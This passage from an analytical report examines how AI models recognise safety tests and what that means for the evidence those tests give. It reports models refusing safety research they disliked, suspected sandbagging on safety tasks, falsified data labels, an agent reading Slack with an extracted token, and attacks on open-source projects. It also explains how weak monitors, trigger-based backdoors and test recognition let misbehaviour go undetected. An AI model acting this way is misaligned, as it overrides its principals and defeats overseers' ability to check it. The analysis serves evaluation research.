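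Later Claude models say more often that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic describes the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in November 2026, suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

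A model's ability to recognise tests also makes a good result harder to interpret. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weak sandbox (an environment meant to confine it), and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Either better values or a better ability to recognise tests could explain the fall.

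Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the problem among its limitations, under a heading that reads in part that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to evaluation awareness. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, and thezvi tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

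### Realistic surroundings and unusual tasks

Testers can try to remove the signs that give a test away. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe one attempt in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four models, working as research assistants inside an AI company, would sabotage AI safety research. Another model played the users and simulated the software tools' responses. The researchers modelled the setting closely on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because existing test software often produced suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake responses.

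They distinguish suspicion that comes from the environment, such as an unconvincing tool response, from suspicion that comes from the task. To isolate the environment, they took real coding sessions by the institute's staff, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks again in the test environment. They then showed models a real session and a test session and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, so the environment contained few clues that it was a test.

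The sabotage scenarios were much easier to identify as tests. Models often pointed out that the situation was more sensitive and the stakes higher than in the real sessions. Better software can't fix this, because few people yet ask a model to change the values of its own successor. With its reasoning switched on, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weak evidence because the researchers could not read its chain of thought.

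Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. The scenarios were easy to recognise as tests, so this is weak evidence about a model that would hide its intentions.

The study contains a small sign that behaviour can carry over from tests to real work. In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research they found objectionable, such as research that would make models less autonomous. Sonnet 4.5 also refused the institute's researchers twice in their actual work, once when a researcher had only asked it to format text describing the test scenarios. Two anecdotes don't establish a rate, and they are weak evidence about sabotage, which has to go unnoticed to work, while a refusal doesn't.

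### GPT-6 Astra under two kinds of test

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that results depend heavily on the kind of test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor rated each model's actions from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the two models were equally prone to serious misbehaviour, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times. In one of Astra's 34 cases, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking permission, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

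Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra in six artificial scenarios and saw a much larger improvement. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Yet Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment or misalignment. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

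A smaller improvement under test can be better evidence that a model has improved outside it. Suppose Astra were as prone to misbehave as Sol but held back whenever it recognised a test, while Sol never held back. Astra would have to recognise 99.5% of the runs to produce Apollo's result. GPT-5.2 could identify at least 98.9% of conventional tests, so recognition alone might account for the whole improvement. To produce the result on coding tasks, Astra would have to recognise 53% of them. It voiced awareness of being tested on 9.6%, so it would have to recognise more than four times as many without saying so. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

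The coding result is therefore moderate evidence that Astra oversteps less often than Sol in everyday work at OpenAI. Apollo's tests provide little evidence about whether Astra would deceive people in situations it classified as unobserved.

Even the coding result has a weakness unrelated to recognition. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, and Astra's is often shorter than Sol's and more often omits incriminating details. Astra can also control its chain of thought better. When OpenAI told the models to reason in a certain style, such as without certain words, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%, in reasoning of similar length. If the monitor caught Astra's serious actions only half as often as Sol's, Astra's 34 flags and Sol's 73 would indicate about the same amount of misbehaviour. OpenAI replies that many highly destructive actions can be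 identified from the actions alone. That is reassuring about deleted data but less so about deception, which can look like an honest mistake from outside.

Transformer, a publication about AI, called it irresponsible of OpenAI to describe Astra as the world's most aligned model on such evidence. It said that a model that writes down less of its reasoning probably recognises more tests than that reasoning shows. It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and led the deployment simulation study. He said he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like.

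Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software outside its task, for example by inventing identities to win developers' trust and get malicious code accepted. When the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that nobody could be harmed, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. The institute adds that in real incidents, other companies' models took such actions after wrongly calling parts of their environment simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers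 little protection.

### Retraining until the model passes

A test can become weaker evidence even if the model never recognises it as a test. A cipher designer who adjusts an algorithm until its output looks random has selected for passing the test, and so has a developer who retrains a model until it passes. The unsafe model described earlier has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 inputs without a failure. If each retraining leaves the fault unchanged and the developer draws a new sample every time, the model has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A pass then provides 4 decibans of evidence that the model is safe, instead of 13. After 50 attempts the chance is 92% and a pass provides only 0.35 decibans. Reusing the same sample is worse, because training can correct the answers to those inputs and leave the fault in place on others.

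Retraining may of course remove the fault, which is its purpose. To find out whether it has, the developer needs a test that played no part in the training. On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to the system card explaining which of its tests met this condition. All the figures in the first three rows are for the models' highest reasoning setting:

| Test | Sol misbehaved | Astra misbehaved | Relation to Astra's training |
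|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a refusal from an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% | Built after training |
| Respecting warnings such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% | Built after training |
| Leaving a decoy flag alone in impossible or very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | Built after the Hugging Face attack; training penalised cheating in other tasks |
| Serious flags in simulated coding | 0.135% | 0.063% | Replayed employees' tasks |

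OpenAI says it did not build any training environments to target the decoy test or reproduce the attack. According to OpenAI, Astra's good results on the test show that lessons from other tasks carried over to an unfamiliar temptation.

Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, as saying that the zeros seem indicative of "whack-a-mole / papering over specific problems" and that the underlying drives may remain. The size of the improvements does little to settle his disagreement with OpenAI. Misbehaviour disappeared in the test modelled on a notorious incident but only halved in ordinary coding, which fits his view. But it fits OpenAI's view about as well, because a model that had learned a general respect for rules would also obey the clearest ones most reliably, and an explicit refusal from a reviewer is clearer than an error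 message.

If a test is built after a model is trained, the model can't have trained on it, but it may have trained on similar tests and may still recognise this one as a test. OpenAI says that tests in which a model voices metagaming should be treated like tests it saw in training, and OpenAI found a great deal of metagaming in the decoy test. Astra's metagaming seemed to be largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A test also stops being new once its results guide the next round of training.

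Developers have to persuade others that they have avoided this trap. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 includes "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk" among the claims supporting its safety argument. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Outsiders can't check such a claim without knowing how the developer trained the model.

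Deployment simulation is harder to train against because users constantly supply new conversations. But the grader usually stays the same, so a developer who retrains until it finds nothing may end up with a model whose faults are ones the grader can't detect.

### If the model cannot tell the difference

The best reply to these doubts is that a model which cannot tell a test from real use cannot choose to misbehave in only one of them. Its answer depends only on its input and on chance, so if test inputs come from exactly the same distribution as real ones, it will fail equally often on both, whatever its aims. Suspicion of being tested does no harm if it is equally common in real use. GPT-5.2, for example, took about one in 20 conversations for a test, whether they were simulated or real. Souly and colleagues apply this reasoning to their sabotage scenarios, arguing that a task which makes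 a model suspicious in a test should also make it suspicious in real use, so the test can still be representative.

The reply is sound for a perfect simulation. OpenAI tested how close Astra's simulation came to this by showing Sol the real and the simulated ending of each coding task. Sol mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time and was right the other 57.4%. If Astra relied on the same signs, the share of tasks it took for tests could be at most about 15 percentage points higher in the simulation than in real use. If it silently suspected 53% of the simulated tasks, it would also suspect about 38% of the real ones. Its rate of serious misbehaviour in real use would then be about 0.084% instead of the measured 0.063%, still well below Sol's 0.135%. This supports OpenAI's comparison well, but Astra is more capable than Sol and may notice signs that Sol missed.

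A high score for realism gives much less protection against a model that misbehaves only when it is certain a task is real. Suppose one real task in 1,000 contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, and real and simulated tasks are otherwise identical. The best possible judge would pick the real task from each pair 50.05% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. A model that misbehaved only when it saw the sign would misbehave in 0.1% of real tasks and no simulated ones. That 0.1% is higher than Astra's measured rate.

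The sign might also be something that a replay of old conversations can't include, such as a news event after the release, a tool that arrived with the new model or a secret phrase. For a cryptographic backdoor, no amount of testing would help. Souly and colleagues accept that they might not catch a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection, or one that waits for some other trigger. Such a model would also behave well in real use for as long as it remained unsure, and nobody can tell from the test how long that would be.

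The argument about suspicious tasks may weaken over time. A model whose training data rarely mentions AI systems doing sensitive safety research will suspect a test whenever it gets such work. That suspicion may fade once companies routinely give models this work and later models learn about it in training. Results showing no misbehaviour from when every such task looked like a test would then no longer apply.

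Even a model that cannot tell a simulation from real work may misbehave too rarely for the simulation to show it. Neither Astra nor Sol was flagged at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. Astra had no such flag in 54,218 tasks, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its rate of these actions in OpenAI employees' coding is about one in 18,000 tasks, provided that the monitor would recognise them.
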